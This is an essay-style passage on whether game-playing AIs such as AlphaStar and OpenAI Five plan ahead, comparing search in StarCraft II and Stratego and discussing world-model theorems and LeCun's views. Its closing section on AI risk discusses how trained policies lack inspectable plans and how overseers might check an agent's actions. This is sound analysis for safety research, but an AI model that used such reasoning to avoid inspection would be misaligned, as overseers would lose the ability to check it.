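An LSTM can also spread a calculation over many steps. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that the best Sokoban agents with memory between steps needed four layers, while the best agents without it needed eight. OpenAI Five ran its LSTM 225 times in half a minute, so it had many steps in which to calculate gradually. But its training traced the effects of memory back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Any longer calculation would have had to develop from shorter ones that were already useful.

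Hidden information makes look-ahead harder as well. In Sokoban, pushing a box always has the same result, which a network can represent with a few connections between neighbouring squares. To foresee a fight in Dota 2, a network would have to represent what five opponents might do, including those it can't see. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

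Real-time games may also reward a network less for learning precise look-ahead. One wrong push can ruin a Sokoban level, and a chess sacrifice is a blunder unless the follow-up works. But a Dota 2 team that walks towards the wrong tower can usually turn back, so a good estimate of which situations tend to go well may be enough for most decisions. If OpenAI Five did look ahead, this most likely covered a few seconds at critical moments, such as when choosing whether a hero with little health should keep fighting. The signs of an attack that can be decoded a minute in advance more likely reflect a general course of action than a simulated sequence of events.

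Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar began by imitating people, who plan. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied had learned in a similar way, by imitating the results of an earlier version's search. Representing the consequences of a move can help a network predict what a planner will do. However, Leela's input contained everything relevant to its predictions, while AlphaStar had to imitate players' decisions without access to their reasons.

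MaNa's win doesn't settle whether AlphaStar looked ahead either. AlphaStar fell for the same raid repeatedly, which looks like a lack of foresight. But Leela sometimes plays the wrong move despite looking ahead, and AlphaStar might likewise have contained a correct forecast but had a strong tendency to defend its base that overrode it.

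## Does adding search or a learned model make play in such games stronger?

Nobody knows whether AlphaStar or OpenAI Five looked ahead internally. The effect of adding explicit look-ahead is easier to measure. Researchers have given trained networks a search procedure in StarCraft II and the board game Stratego, and counted how many more games the networks won. OpenAI also used search to choose heroes before Dota 2 matches.

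### Choosing heroes by search

In a draft, two teams take turns picking heroes from a shared pool, and no hero can appear twice. There are 6,188 possible teams, and each leaves 12 heroes that can form 792 opposing teams, for a total of 4,900,896 line-ups that OpenAI's program looked up. Berner and colleagues took the network's estimated chance of winning from the first few frames of a game, when little except the heroes varies.

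The program then used minimax, working backwards from the complete line-ups and assuming that each side would make its best pick. If one hero gives a 70% chance of winning against a bad reply but 55% against a good one, and another gives at least 58% against any reply, the program picks the second.

This explains why the estimate jumped from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. The starting estimate already assumed the best picks by both teams, so it could rise only if OG made a pick that the program rated as a mistake. The program's own next two picks didn't change the estimate, because it already assumed them. OG's second and third picks were also mistakes by this measure, but its last two were the ones the program would have picked for OG.

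This search was exhaustive, but its results depended on the accuracy of the estimates it started from. One of OG's last two picks was Riki, a hero that people play very differently from OpenAI Five. The network also gave a low value to Earthshaker, because OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of one of that hero's abilities. A human team that used Earthshaker well would have been stronger than the network's estimate implied. Berner and colleagues don't report how OpenAI Five would have done with a simpler drafting method, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to its wins.

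### Why search is harder during the match

The hero draft in Dota 2 suits search because, unlike the match itself, it is turn-based, has no hidden information and consists of only ten picks.

The most obvious problem for search is the number of possible actions. Chess has about 35 moves per position, so there are about 1,225 ways to play the next two moves. StarCraft II has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, which gives about 10^52 combinations over two steps. Human games last 11 minutes on average, and players act at about 1,250 separate moments. A StarCraft program could limit its search to a few actions that its network suggested, as AlphaGo did, but it would examine a far smaller share of its options than AlphaGo and depend more on those suggestions.

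Both players also act at the same time. A chess program can look for the opponent's best reply because the opponent sees each move before answering it. A StarCraft player who sends an army left or right doesn't know where the enemy army is going. As in rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy may be to choose unpredictably among the options, which a search for the single best move won't find.

Hidden information causes a deeper problem, because the value of a move can depend on things that aren't on the board. In an invented example, a few enemy soldiers appear at the edge of the fog. They may be the front of the main army or a small group sent as a bluff. The main army is nearby half the time. When it is, the opponent always advances, and when it isn't, the opponent bluffs with probability b. Attacking the soldiers gains 2 if they are a bluff and loses 1 if they aren't. The average result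 of attacking is

(2b − 1) / (1 + b)

Attacking is worth −1 if the opponent never bluffs and +0.5 if the opponent always bluffs, even though the visible position is the same in both cases. The value depends on how the opponent would have behaved in a situation that may not have occurred. The opponent's best rate of bluffing depends in turn on how often the player attacks, so a program can't work out the two separately.

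In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that the most successful earlier programs transformed imperfect-information games using the information that all players share. This requires more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. Texas hold'em poker has only 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

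### Search in StarCraft II

In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind trained several StarCraft II agents using only recorded human games, about 1.4 million of them, and compared ways of improving on imitation, including search.

One of these agents was based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model and searches with it. StarCraft II's engine couldn't serve as the model during a match, because it needs the positions of hidden units. The agent instead:

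1. turned its current observation into a vector of numbers;
2. used a learned model to predict how an action would change that vector;
3. estimated the next actions and the chance of winning from the new vector, then repeated the process.

The model was trained to predict only players' actions and the results of games, and it never predicted the map. Because there were so many possible actions, the search considered only 20 that the imitated policy suggested, and considering more didn't help. The search improved only the type of action and the delay before the next one, while the imitated policy still decided which units to use and where to send them.

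Mathieu and colleagues rated the agents on an Elo scale, with the game's "very hard" bot set at 1,000. That bot is the strongest built-in one that doesn't rely on unfair advantages.

| Agent | Elo | Win rate against the "very hard" bot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,380 | 88% |
| MuZero version, no search | 1,425 | 92% |
| Imitation, then further training on wins by top players | 1,485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic, no search | 1,548 | 98% |
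| Emphatic offline actor-critic, no search | 1,563 | 97% |
| MuZero version with search | 1,578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar, final version | 2,968 | 100% |

The two MuZero rows use the same network, so comparing them isolates the effect of search. Search added 153 points, which corresponds to winning about 71% of games against the version without it. It also raised the agent's win rate against the strongest reference agent from 30% to 50%, but slowed its decisions.

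However, the two actor-critic agents came within 30 points of the searching agent without any search. Like AlphaStar, they improved an imitated policy using a value function, but they learned only from recorded games. This extra training took about 10% more data than imitation alone. It built most of the improvement that search provides into the policy, so these agents didn't have to calculate it at every step of a match. Mathieu and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so the small differences among the top three may be due to chance.

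Using search during training failed in StarCraft II. MuZero normally trains its policy to imitate the results of its search, but here the policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose values the network greatly overestimated. The researchers suspect that the search tried actions that were rare or missing in the human games. The network's value estimates for such actions are unreliable, and picking the action with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value is overestimated.

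The same method worked well on Atari games, where *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports its best results with search in both training and play. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so recorded games are much more likely to include all of them.

The experiment shows that even a very limited search can help a modest StarCraft agent. It is weaker evidence about AlphaStar, whose final version was almost 1,400 points stronger after training with several orders of magnitude more computing power. A stronger policy might leave less for search to improve, or its better value estimates might make search more effective. Mathieu and colleagues didn't test search with the final AlphaStar.

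### Stratego with and without search

Stratego provides a better test because a program with search has beaten the best human player. Each player arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent can see where each piece stands, but not its type until a battle reveals it. The game has more possible states than Go, about 10^535 compared with 10^360. Unlike StarCraft II, it is turn-based and doesn't require speed.

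DeepMind's DeepNash learned to play Stratego without a model or search. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) considered existing search methods intractable for the game. Google DeepMind (2022) added that modelling the opponent's pieces would be ineffective early in the game, when the program knows little about them.

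DeepNash used a training method designed to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. The method penalised the policy for moving away from a reference policy until learning converged, then made the result the new reference and repeated. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place.

Sokota and colleagues think DeepNash's result on Gravon overstates its strength. Most good players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents didn't know they were playing a bot with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, where players did know, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players it met beat it.

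Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, then beat Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program wouldn't adapt. Ataraxos also learned through self-play, but it searches before each move:

1. A belief network guesses the types of the opponent's hidden pieces, based on what has happened in the game.
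2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game on for up to 40 moves, with its own network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the value estimates for the positions it reaches.
4. It adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves with higher values, then draws a move at random from the result.

The last step follows this formula, in which Q is a move's average value, p is the network's probability for it, and u is its probability under random play:

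new probability ∝ exp[(Q + 0.02 log p + 0.002 log u) / 0.022]

Suppose the network gives move A 70% and move B 30%, and the search values A at 0.10 and B at 0.12. If random play would choose A and B equally often, the formula raises B to about 53%. Without the term for the network's probability, that small difference in value would raise B to more than 99.9%.

This restraint turned out to be essential. Sokota and colleagues rated several versions of the program:

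| Version | Elo | Computing time per move |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 | 0.004 seconds |
| Shorter search: 10 moves ahead, 200 simulated games | 2,169 | 0.26 seconds |
| Full search: 40 moves ahead, 1,000 simulated games | 2,218 | 1.26 seconds |
| Full search, with beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 | 1.07 seconds |
| Full search, without the pull towards the network's probabilities | 1,733 | 1.26 seconds |

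The full search added 123 points, enough to win about two thirds of games against the network alone. Without the pull towards the network's probabilities, the program was 362 points weaker than with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that it overfitted to quirks of its network, which it used to simulate both players. Such a search rates a move highly even if the move works only because the simulated opponent makes an odd mistake. KataGo's search had a related problem because it relied on its network's incorrect evaluation of rings.

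The belief network mattered too. When the beliefs were not based on the opponent's style of play, search added only 53 points. The margins of error are about 40 points, but the result fits the bluffing example, in which the value of attacking depends on how the opponent tends to behave.

Sokota and colleagues also tested the program with and without search against people. They used Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, because the belief network for that game was still training when the matches began:

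| Opponent | World ranking | Program | Wins, losses and draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | no search | 29–17–4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | no search | 36–12–2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | no search | 26–21–3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | search | 31–14–5 |

If a draw counts as half a win, search raised the program's score against Niemeijer from 55% to 67%. With only fifty games, luck could explain a difference of this size. But Niemeijer had already learned about the program's style in the first series, which should have helped him in the second, and the result agrees with the larger gain in the ratings.

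Comparing DeepNash with Ataraxos can't show what search adds, because the programs differ in many other ways. Ataraxos used a different type of network, separate training for arranging and moving pieces, a very fast simulator, and a training method that made smaller updates as learning progressed. It also skipped training on moves whose results were close to what the network predicted, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and the final program stronger. The two programs never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works.

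Training DeepNash cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million, while training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Search contributed little to this saving, since the network that chose moves learned without it.

Search also helped in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players form a team against a third. Ataraxos's network beat the previous best program by 0.152 points a deal without using search and by 0.199 with it.

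### A real-time game without search

Stratego players have time to think, while Generals.io is closer to the pace of StarCraft II. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players expand across a grid under a fog of war and try to capture the enemy's base. Both players move at the same time, once every half second, which limits how much a program can gain from speed.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained only by playing against its current self. Like OpenAI Five, it learned with PPO, but its only reward was for winning or losing. It used no league, data from human games or search. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

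The agent did receive some help. At first, the bases were only two to six squares apart, so that even random movement sometimes won, and the researchers increased the distance as the agent improved. The agent's input included a memory of important discoveries, such as the location of the enemy base. It also included the opponent's total army and land over the past 512 turns. These totals are public, and a player can infer a lot from them about what is happening in the fog.

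Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft II. On the largest map, an agent chooses among fewer than 5,000 actions, compared with 10^26 in StarCraft II. But Generals.io still requires players to scout, bluff and decide when to invest in future production. An agent without search did this better than the best humans, and it kept winning across 256 games against the same person, far more games than any professional played against AlphaStar.

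### Language models that predict the next five seconds

More recent StarCraft II agents use language models, which choose actions after reading a written description of the game. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave one such agent a learned world model called StarWM. Unlike the MuZero agent's model, StarWM predicts what the player will see, including resources, buildings and units, five seconds after a given set of actions.

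The language model proposes actions, StarWM predicts their results, and the language model then confirms or changes its proposal. In one example, the agent planned to build a supply depot, which raises the limit on the size of its army. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals while the agent still had plenty of unused supply. The agent trained a worker instead.

Zhang and colleagues trained StarWM on about 50,000 examples from games between a scripted agent and the built-in bots. They compared its predictions with those of a trivial method that assumes nothing will change in five seconds:

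| Prediction | Error if nothing changes | StarWM's error |
|---|---|---|
| Own minerals (relative error) | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Progress of own construction and training (percentage points) | 24.81 | 0.43 |
| Types and positions of own units | 8.37 | 3.46 |
| Types and positions of enemy units | 16.13 | 18.09 |

StarWM had learned how the player's own economy works, but it predicted the enemy's position less accurately than a baseline that assumed nothing would change. The enemy's position depends on hidden information and another player's decisions. Planning with such a model can prevent wasted resources, but it won't reliably predict an ambush.

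The world model still raised the agent's win rate by 30%, 15% and 30% against the built-in bots at the Hard, Harder and VeryHard levels. All the games were on one map, with both sides playing Terran. Adding a method that summarises the game so far produced the best results.

These agents are far behind AlphaStar. They struggle against bots no stronger than one that Mathieu and colleagues' imitation agent beat in 88% of games and the final AlphaStar beat every time. AlphaStar also beat nearly all human players, while Zhang and colleagues measured progress only against bots. Their agents used fairly small language models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the largest models of 2026 could do. A proposed League of Legends match between xAI's language model Grok 5 and a professional team would be a much harder test. The game is similar to Dota 2. It is unclear whether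 the match has taken place.

### Necessary, useful or cheaper?

Search isn't necessary for superhuman play under hidden information. The search-free networks for Barrage and Generals.io both beat the best human players. Ataraxos would probably have beaten Niemeijer at full Stratego without search too. Its 85% score against him corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Without the 123 points that search added, its expected score would be about 74%, although ratings from games between programs may not apply exactly to a human opponent.

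However, adding search to a fixed network improved play by more than 100 points in both StarCraft II and Stratego. The gain depends on good value estimates, and in Stratego the program also had to stay close to its network's original policy.

Whether search takes less computing than extra training to gain the same strength depends on how often the program will play. Ataraxos's belief network needed about a seventh as much processor time to train as the networks that chose its moves and starting positions. That is little extra training for a gain of 123 points, but search also made each move take about 300 times as much computing. Sokota and colleagues don't report how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. In StarCraft II, Mathieu and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from a little more training, with no extra computing during play.

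The time needed for search would be a serious obstacle for AlphaStar. It observed the game about every 370 milliseconds, while Ataraxos's full search took more than a second on a powerful processor. A program could use a fast network for fights and search more slowly over decisions such as when to build a new base. StarWM's predictions are most accurate for these economic decisions, but they extend only five seconds ahead, and evaluating a new base would require predictions minutes ahead.

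## Does strategy require simulating consequences?

Search makes programs stronger, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five beat expert players without using any during a match. It is tempting to conclude that a machine can be a good strategist without thinking ahead. Written out, the argument is short:

1. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played strategically.
2. They did not simulate the consequences of their actions when choosing them.
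3. Therefore, playing strategically does not require simulating consequences.

A single example of strategic play without simulating consequences would show that strategy doesn't require simulation. Whether AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are such examples depends on what "strategic" and "simulate" mean.

If playing strategically means weighing the consequences of one's actions, then strategy requires simulation by definition, whatever happens in the games. The question is only interesting if "strategically" describes behaviour, such as accepting a loss now for a larger gain later and changing approach in response to the opponent. OpenAI Five clearly accepted losses for later gains, for example when it gave up its own easiest lane to control the opponents'. Both agents were worse at adapting. OpenAI Five bought items from fixed lists, and AlphaStar often scouted too little to notice an unusual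 attack in time. But they beat nearly everyone they played, in games where a player who never adapts does badly, so it would be odd to deny that they played strategically at all.

### Three meanings of "simulate"

| What counts as simulating | Did the agents do it during a match? | Does the argument work? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit planning | no | yes |
| Internal look-ahead | unknown | unknown |
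| Relying on a stored estimate | yes | no |

The argument is strongest against the claim that strategy requires explicit planning. Neither program planned explicitly during a match, and OpenAI Five's search to choose heroes ended before play began. A player can therefore make good strategic decisions in games as complicated as StarCraft II and Dota 2 without running a search at the time.

There is too little evidence to conclude that OpenAI Five looks ahead internally. Raiman and colleagues could read upcoming attacks from its hidden state, but they didn't test whether that information influenced its choices. If the network did look ahead, it would not be a counterexample to the claim that strategy requires looking ahead, but it wouldn't prove the claim either. To prove it, a researcher would have to disable the look-ahead and find that strategic play disappears while simpler skills, such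 as choosing a target, survive.

The argument fails if relying on a stored estimate counts as simulating, because training used value functions that summarised how similar situations had turned out, and the policies' preferences still reflect those summaries. But this stretches the word a long way. Suppose the rules of Dota 2 changed so that destroying a tower gave the attackers nothing. A player who simulates could leave the tower alone straight away. A player relying on a stored estimate would still favour attacking until many more games had lowered it, because the estimate records that attacks on towers went well but not why. Almost any policy trained with a value function would also count as simulating, including one that only balances a pole, so the requirement would have little to do with strategy.

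### Where the foresight came from

AlphaStar may owe its strategy to people who thought ahead. A professional who invents an opening works out how opponents could respond, and AlphaStar learned such openings from recorded games. A version trained without human data was weaker than the easiest bot in the game. AlphaStar therefore shows that a player can use a strategy without repeating the reasoning behind it, much as a chess player can use a memorised opening, but it doesn't show that good strategies arise without anyone simulating consequences.

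The same objection is weak against OpenAI Five, whose policy learned from self-play. People did write its lists of items to buy and reward it for gold and towers, but the agent that OpenAI rewarded only for winning also learned to coordinate its fights late in the game. The agent that beat the best human players at Generals.io is an even better example, because it had no human games to copy and was rewarded only for the result.

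Another objection is that what looks like strategy is really a large stock of reactions. The forum post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* similarly denies that AlphaStar reasons about what an opponent could do in reply. But OpenAI Five's network could not have stored a separate reaction for each situation, because its 45,000 years of play come to about ten trillion time steps, or 67,000 per parameter. It had to treat many situations alike and respond sensibly to new ones by their resemblance to old ones.

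That can still be a set of more general reactions. Like Chollet's imaginary table, these reactions should fail when a fairly small pool of examples is a poor guide to the best action. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also describes this limit. The defeats by split-pushing and by MaNa's Warp Prism look like failures of this kind. Most situations in Dota 2 and StarCraft II evidently don't cause such failures, or the agents would have lost far more often.

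The objection does little to weaken the argument, because if a stock of reactions is enough to beat the world champions, playing Dota 2 strategically doesn't require simulating consequences. Anyone who still calls this "not really strategy" has to define strategy by how a player thinks, and game results can't show whether a player is strategic in that sense.

In a sense, the agents did simulate consequences, but during training. The game engine played out the results of trillions of actions, and the policy is a compressed record of what happened. The conclusion that strategy doesn't require simulating consequences therefore applies only to the moment of choice. The need for this training also limits where the method works. OpenAI Five could lose millions of games and use up only computing time, while a general or a company director usually gets one attempt.

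The most far-reaching objection is that each policy served one game and one goal. Nobody could instruct OpenAI Five to keep a match going for exactly an hour, or to protect one particular tower above all else. A program with an accurate model of Dota 2 could pursue a new goal by changing how it scores simulated futures. Perhaps an agent needs a model when it must achieve many different goals, including ones it has never practised. There is now a mathematical result on this question.

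### What a general agent has to know

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that simply sense and act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for agents that can pursue many goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- **The environment** has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the complete state. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what happens after each action never change.
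- **The goals** are built from simple parts, such as "reach this state next" or "reach this state eventually". A goal can chain several parts in order and can offer alternatives joined by "or". The length of the longest chain is the goal's depth, n.
- **The agent** receives a goal as an input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

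Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.07 at depth 1,000.

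The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. A researcher asks it to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most r times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than r times. Its first turn shows which result it predicts is more likely.

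| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The researcher raises r step by step. A perfect robot switches from right to left at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A robot with δ = 0.4 could choose wrongly at 7 and switch at 8, so less competent agents give less accurate estimates. The researcher repeats this for every state, action and outcome to get a model that can simulate the whole environment.

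Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models still had a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains of goals.

The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents. If every goal must come true immediately after the first action, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time and knocking opens it 20% of the time. Pushing is the right choice, and would still be if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can narrow down the probabilities from the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent.

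This gives a precise version of the idea that longer-term goals require more knowledge of the world. But the theorem concerns what information a policy contains, and Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan. The robot would make the same choices whether it calculated the odds of each result before turning or had learned the right reaction to each value of r during training.

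The wording of the result has therefore caused some confusion. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version *General agents need world models*, but "contain" would be more accurate than "need". Suwandi's title, *No World Model, No General AI*, is even stronger. It is fair if "world model" means predictive information somewhere in the policy, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a general AI must have a separate component for imagining the future, which nobody has proved.

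### How far the theorem reaches

StarCraft II and Dota 2 players can't see the complete state, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. For agents that choose at random, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or goal would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that choices between just two chains of goals are enough, so the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

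The extension to hidden information depends on goals that concern the true state of the world, which an agent can achieve without noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing how the hidden part of the world works. The best policy in the proof makes one informed choice at the start, then moves at random until the required situations have come up. This works because no goal has a deadline, whereas a StarCraft player who moved at random would soon lose their base. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

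OpenAI Five falls outside both versions because it never received a goal as an input. Its only goal was to win, which has a depth of n = 1. Depth counts the parts of a goal, not the actions needed to achieve it, so "eventually destroy the enemy's ancient" is a one-part goal even if it takes 20,000 decisions. At n = 1, the formula divides by zero and puts no limit on the error. The exception for short-sighted agents doesn't apply either, since it covers only goals that must come true one step later. The mathematics therefore leaves open whether OpenAI Five's policy contained a model of Dota 2.

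Winning involves many smaller goals, such as taking towers and surviving fights, but OpenAI Five decided for itself how to handle them. The proof depends on asking an agent to choose between outcomes, such as losing a tower and losing a hero, and a researcher couldn't ask OpenAI Five to do that.

AlphaStar comes closer when it receives z, the summary of a strategy taken from a human replay. The instruction to construct 20 particular units and buildings in order is a chain of depth 20. But z lists only things for AlphaStar to produce. It can't represent alternatives, the opponent's army or the result of a fight. At best, a researcher could use it to recover how AlphaStar's own economy works. Training also only encouraged AlphaStar to follow z, with rewards that were active some of the time, so it might fail at a build order nobody had ever used.

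StarCraft II also breaks the assumptions. The proof requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, but mineral fields run out, and a player who has lost can't get back to the opening. Human opponents learn, which changes the probabilities. DeepMind gave AlphaStar no z when it played on Battle.net, so the agent that reached Grandmaster had only the goal of winning.

The theorem is therefore compatible with AlphaStar and OpenAI Five having no world model. It would be much more relevant to an agent that could carry out almost any instruction in StarCraft II, such as keeping two bases alive for ten minutes and then losing one on purpose. Such an agent would have to know a great deal about how the game works, even if no one had designed it to learn a model.

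### LeCun's case for planning

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and founded AMI Labs, is the best-known advocate of building agents around a world model. In *World Models* (2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, he distinguishes two ways to build an agent. One maps the current state directly to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". The other uses a world model to predict the results of different actions, and searches for actions that accomplish the task. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as calling prediction "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

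LeCun's planner would work at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the highest level would decide to get to the airport, and lower levels would work out how to leave the building and find a taxi. Its model would predict only an abstract description of what matters for the task. LeCun advises researchers to plan with such a model instead of using reinforcement learning, except when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result and reinforcement learning is needed to correct the model or the way the agent scores outcomes.

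Part of the disagreement about world models is over what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several kinds of system that people call world models, including video generators and learned simulators. LeCun excludes video generators and simulators. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate set of transition probabilities, even if someone has to extract it from the agent's choices. An agent could easily have a world model by their definition but not by LeCun's.

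AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are the kind of agent LeCun criticises, because they turned observations directly into actions. They are good evidence that such agents can act well over long periods. But his complaint that agents need to imitate enormous numbers of examples or train in massive simulations applies to them, and the tricks that beat them support his doubts about reliability.

However, LeCun overstates both sides of the contrast. An agent that turns observations directly into actions can still predict the effects of its actions. The Sokoban network described earlier has this form, yet it represents where a push would lead and uses this to choose its moves. Predicting consequences also doesn't guarantee reliability. KataGo has the exact rules of Go and searches ahead on every move, but it still loses to a trick that amateurs can learn to avoid.

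LeCun is also concerned mainly with new tasks rather than familiar games. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish such tasks with little or no training. *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes a speech in Seoul in which he acknowledged that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but pointed out that robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five aren't evidence against his view, because each had practised one game for longer than any human could.

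### Strategy at the top of the scale

Researchers who measure planning often assume that strategy needs simulation. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, had annotators rate 100 small video games by how much planning each demands. Part of their scale reads roughly as follows:

| Level | What the game demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking one step ahead | dodging a slow projectile |
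| 3 | simulating several steps and comparing a few outcomes | a medium-difficulty Sudoku |
| 4 | deep search through many branches | high-level chess or Go |
| 5 | strategic planning with several aims under uncertainty | a grand strategy game |

The scale places strategy above deep search, which seems to imply that a strategist has to do everything a chess player does and more. StarCraft II fits level 5 well, since players have to manage an economy and an army against an opponent they mostly can't see. AlphaStar played it without even the one-step simulation that an explicit planner would need at level 1.

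The scale is a reasonable description of people trying an unfamiliar game. The participants in Ying and colleagues' study played each game once, for two minutes. With so little practice, working out what will happen next may be the only way to play well. But AlphaStar's agents trained for 44 days. The amount of planning a game requires therefore depends on the player's experience as well as the game, and a high score at level 5 doesn't show that a program simulates anything.

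The study's results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Ying and colleagues tested seven AI models from 2025, which had no chance to train on the games. The models averaged 3.6% of the human score on games that mainly required planning, compared with 15.5% on games that mainly required visual processing. But only four games were in the planning group, and the models may have scored poorly on them for other reasons.

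### Pursuing a goal without a planner

The argument matters for AI risk because it affects which systems deserve close attention. If strategy required an explicit world model, developers could treat any system without one as incapable of working towards a distant goal. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, noted in *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) that OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaGo, could carry out long-term plans using only its network, "without explicitly modelling how the game will unfold". He added that agents might quickly become very good at planning once researchers learn how to train them for it. He thought training methods would probably be the bottleneck because the skill is so vague and general.

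AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are counterexamples to the claim that an AI needs an explicit world model to pursue a goal strategically. Both kept working towards a win over thousands of decisions, against opponents trying to stop them. The theorem makes the claim harder to defend for more general systems, because a system that reliably achieves many long chains of goals must contain predictive information about its environment, even if nobody gave it an explicit world model. Looking for such a component in a system's design is therefore a poor way to judge what the system can do.

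The success of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five doesn't show that a well-trained policy could carry out a long project in the real world. Each practised a single game repeatedly in a fast and perfectly accurate simulator, with a clear result at the end of every match. Nobody can rehearse running a company or a political campaign in this way. A system could still learn general skills from many smaller tasks and apply them to a larger one, but these two agents provide no evidence of that, because each learned only its own game.

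It also doesn't follow that the agents wanted to win. Ants build complex nests because evolution favoured ants that behaved in certain ways, and no ant needs to know what a nest is for. Training may likewise have given OpenAI Five habits that usually led it to destroy the enemy's ancient, without any representation of winning as an aim. If the rules changed so that destroying the ancient meant defeat, a player that wanted to win would stop attacking it on learning of the change, while a player acting only from habit would carry on. Opponents have to deal with the attacks either way, but someone trying to predict the agent's behaviour in a new situation needs to know which kind of player it is.

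An advantage of an explicit planner is that people can inspect its plan and the consequences it predicts before it acts. LeCun also proposes having the planner check each predicted state against safety limits. A trained policy has no such plan to inspect. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could instead extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check what the agent's actions would lead to. But their method needs an agent that accepts many different goals, so it wouldn't have worked on OpenAI Five.

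An extracted model also wouldn't reveal how the agent makes its decisions. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* examines whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes must have the internal structure of an agent. OpenAI Five steered most of its games to one outcome, the destruction of the enemy's ancient, but it was less robust against the team that avoided its fights and beat it ten times in a row. Even a full account of its network would therefore leave the general question open.
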